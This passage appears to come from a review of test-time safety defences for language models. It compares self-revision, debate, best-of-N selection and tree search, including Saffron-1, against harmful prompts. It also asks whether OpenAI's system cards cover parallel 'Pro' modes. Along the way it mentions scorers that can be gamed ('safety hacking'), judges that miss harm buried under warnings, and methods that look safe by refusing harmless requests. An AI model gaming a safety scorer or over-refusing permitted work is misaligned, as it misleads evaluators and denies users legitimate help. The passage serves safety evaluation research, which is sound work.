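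Unguided revision made answers safer on HarmBench, but Yang and colleagues found that it made them less safe. Under the two-state chain, one possible explanation is that revision helps only if first drafts are unsafe often enough. Asad and colleagues' results fit this. Across six models and two prompt sets, unguided revision raised the unsafe rate in only two of twelve cases, the two with the lowest starting rates. Phi-3.5-mini went from 5.7% to 5.9% on CoSafe, and the DeepSeek model from 5.5% to 8.0%. Different models, judges and revision prompts could also explain the conflict.

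The debate with a questioner used an additional model, GPT-4o-mini, to challenge the other models' answers. Asad and colleagues report consistent improvements even with a weaker open model in this role. Guided self-revision produced about 35% fewer tokens per turn than debate, so they gave it extra rounds until the total token counts nearly matched. It still did worse than three rounds of debate, and for some models the extra revisions temporarily raised the unsafe rate.

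That result probably doesn't apply to plain debate, which was much less safe than guided revision on HarmBench. The debaters in the matched test seem to have had a memory of lessons from earlier failures, an advantage that extra tokens can't make up for, so the test doesn't compare debate and revision alone.

### Best-of-N selection and tree search

A safety scorer can also guide a reply while the model is writing it. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N selection with two such methods in *Saffron-1*. Beam search extends several unfinished replies in different ways and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing the next step. Both often work well on reasoning problems.

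The researchers used Llama 3 8B as the model and the small classifier Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer, and made each reply start in a harmful direction. The table gives attack success in percent on two collections of prompts, with the same amount of computation for every defence:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
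| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N selection | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

Tree search did worse than best-of-N selection because its scoring takes more computation. It runs the scorer on many possible continuations at every step, while best-of-N runs it once per finished reply. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of continuations in beam search from two to four, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose by a factor of 2.6. Looking two steps further ahead in Monte Carlo tree search lowered attack success only from 90.6% to 87.5%. These percentages fit a test of 32 requests, so the second drop may reflect a single request.

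Saffron-1 uses a scorer that rates every possible next token in one run. An ordinary scorer needs 50 runs to compare 50 possible tokens. To build the new scorer, the researchers trained a copy of Llama Guard to predict the original's scores for 4 million partial texts. The search avoids any token that never appeared in the training data, because the scorer's prediction for it would be arbitrary. When replies share a beginning, the search also reuses the calculations for that part. Saffron-1 needed roughly a third as much computation as best-of-N to reduce attack success to about 40%.

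Saffron-1 inherits Llama Guard's mistakes, and searching directly for high scores could lead to safety hacking. Replies also stopped after 32 tokens, so the test gives little evidence about harm that appears later. Because both collections contain only harmful or offensive requests, the comparison can't show whether Saffron-1 refuses harmless ones.

Tree search's ranking depends on how often it runs the scorer. InferenceGuard, a tree search that did beat best-of-N selection, scores text in blocks as long as an entire reply was in the Saffron-1 experiment. Longer blocks mean fewer runs of the scorer but fewer chances to stop a reply early.

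### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Comparing methods at an equal number of answers can favour self-revision, because that count leaves out the tokens used for criticism. Suppose a model's first draft is unsafe with probability 0.2, and each round of revision repairs half of the unsafe drafts and makes 2% of the safe ones unsafe. After four rounds, or five answers in all, the risk is 0.047, slightly better than the 0.058 from a majority vote of five. But if each criticism is as long as an answer, the tokens for five answers cover a first draft and only two rounds of revision, which leaves a risk of 0.076 and makes voting safer. A complete count would also include the text that a model reads and the runs of any scorer.

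The size of the budget can also reverse a ranking. With the earlier scorer that has a blind spot for 2% of samples, best-of-N selection gives a risk of 0.065 at three samples, and voting gives 0.104. At five samples, the risk from selection rises to 0.096 and the risk from voting falls to 0.058. A comparison should therefore cover several budgets and, for the same reason, several numbers of attacker attempts.

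The same judge should score answers from every method, but the comparison may still be biased. Revised answers often contain warnings, which could lead the judge to miss harmful details further down. Suppose 6% of answers chosen by voting are harmful and the judge catches all of them, while 9% of revised answers are harmful and it catches only half. The measured rates are 6% and 4.5%, so the less safe method appears safer. Detecting this error requires people to check a sample of answers from each method. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) provides 11,100 human-labelled interactions for testing judges, although a judge could still do worse on revised answers than on those interactions.

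The instructions for the critic and the choice of scorer matter at least as much as the method. On HarmBench, guided revision was far safer than the best possible selection among three samples, but unguided revision was less safe. Wachi and colleagues tested selection with two reward models and found unsafe rates of 13.4% and 6.8%, so a revision method with a rate of 10% would be safer than the first but less safe than the second. The fairest comparison would give the critic and the scorer the same written criteria and use a different model as the final judge.

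If a comparison tests only harmful requests, a method can appear safest simply by refusing more. Suppose method A gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while method B's rates are 8% and 5%. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, A gives three fewer unsafe answers than B but refuses 2,475 more harmless requests. Which method is better depends on how serious the harm is. Researchers could adjust both methods until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how often they give unsafe answers. Asad and colleagues tested harmless questions and found few refusals, but they report this only for the debaters with memory.

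### Safety reports for products that sample in parallel

The same gap exists for some commercial products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with a setting that uses parallel computation at answer time. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

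In the separate results on biological knowledge, Pro scored 39.3% on a biochemistry test, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, just above the expert baseline of 80%, which GPT-5.5 didn't reach. But the card doesn't include Pro in its main table of disallowed content or mention it in the section on jailbreaks.

This is still more than OpenAI did for GPT-5, when it didn't rerun its safety evaluations in the parallel setting. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card of its own, and argues that a parallel mode can be meaningfully more capable in dangerous areas. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra would also have a Pro version. The safety, robustness and alignment chapters of OpenAI's system card for Astra have no section on such a mode.

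Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thinks it is usually fine to test Pro only where the difference matters. For refusals, whether this is fine depends on how Pro combines its samples, which OpenAI doesn't explain. If a model gives an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time, choosing one of 16 samples could result in an unsafe answer anywhere from almost never to 1.6% of the time. The single-sample result is a good proxy if the selection rule has little effect on safety, but someone has to measure that effect.

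The direct test is to run the existing refusal and jailbreak evaluations on the Pro version. Outside researchers could approximate this, as a commenter on the same forum post suggested, by sampling the ordinary model many times, having another model choose the best response, and comparing the result with a single response. This would show whether a plausible selection rule changes the rate of unsafe answers, though it wouldn't reproduce OpenAI's hidden method.
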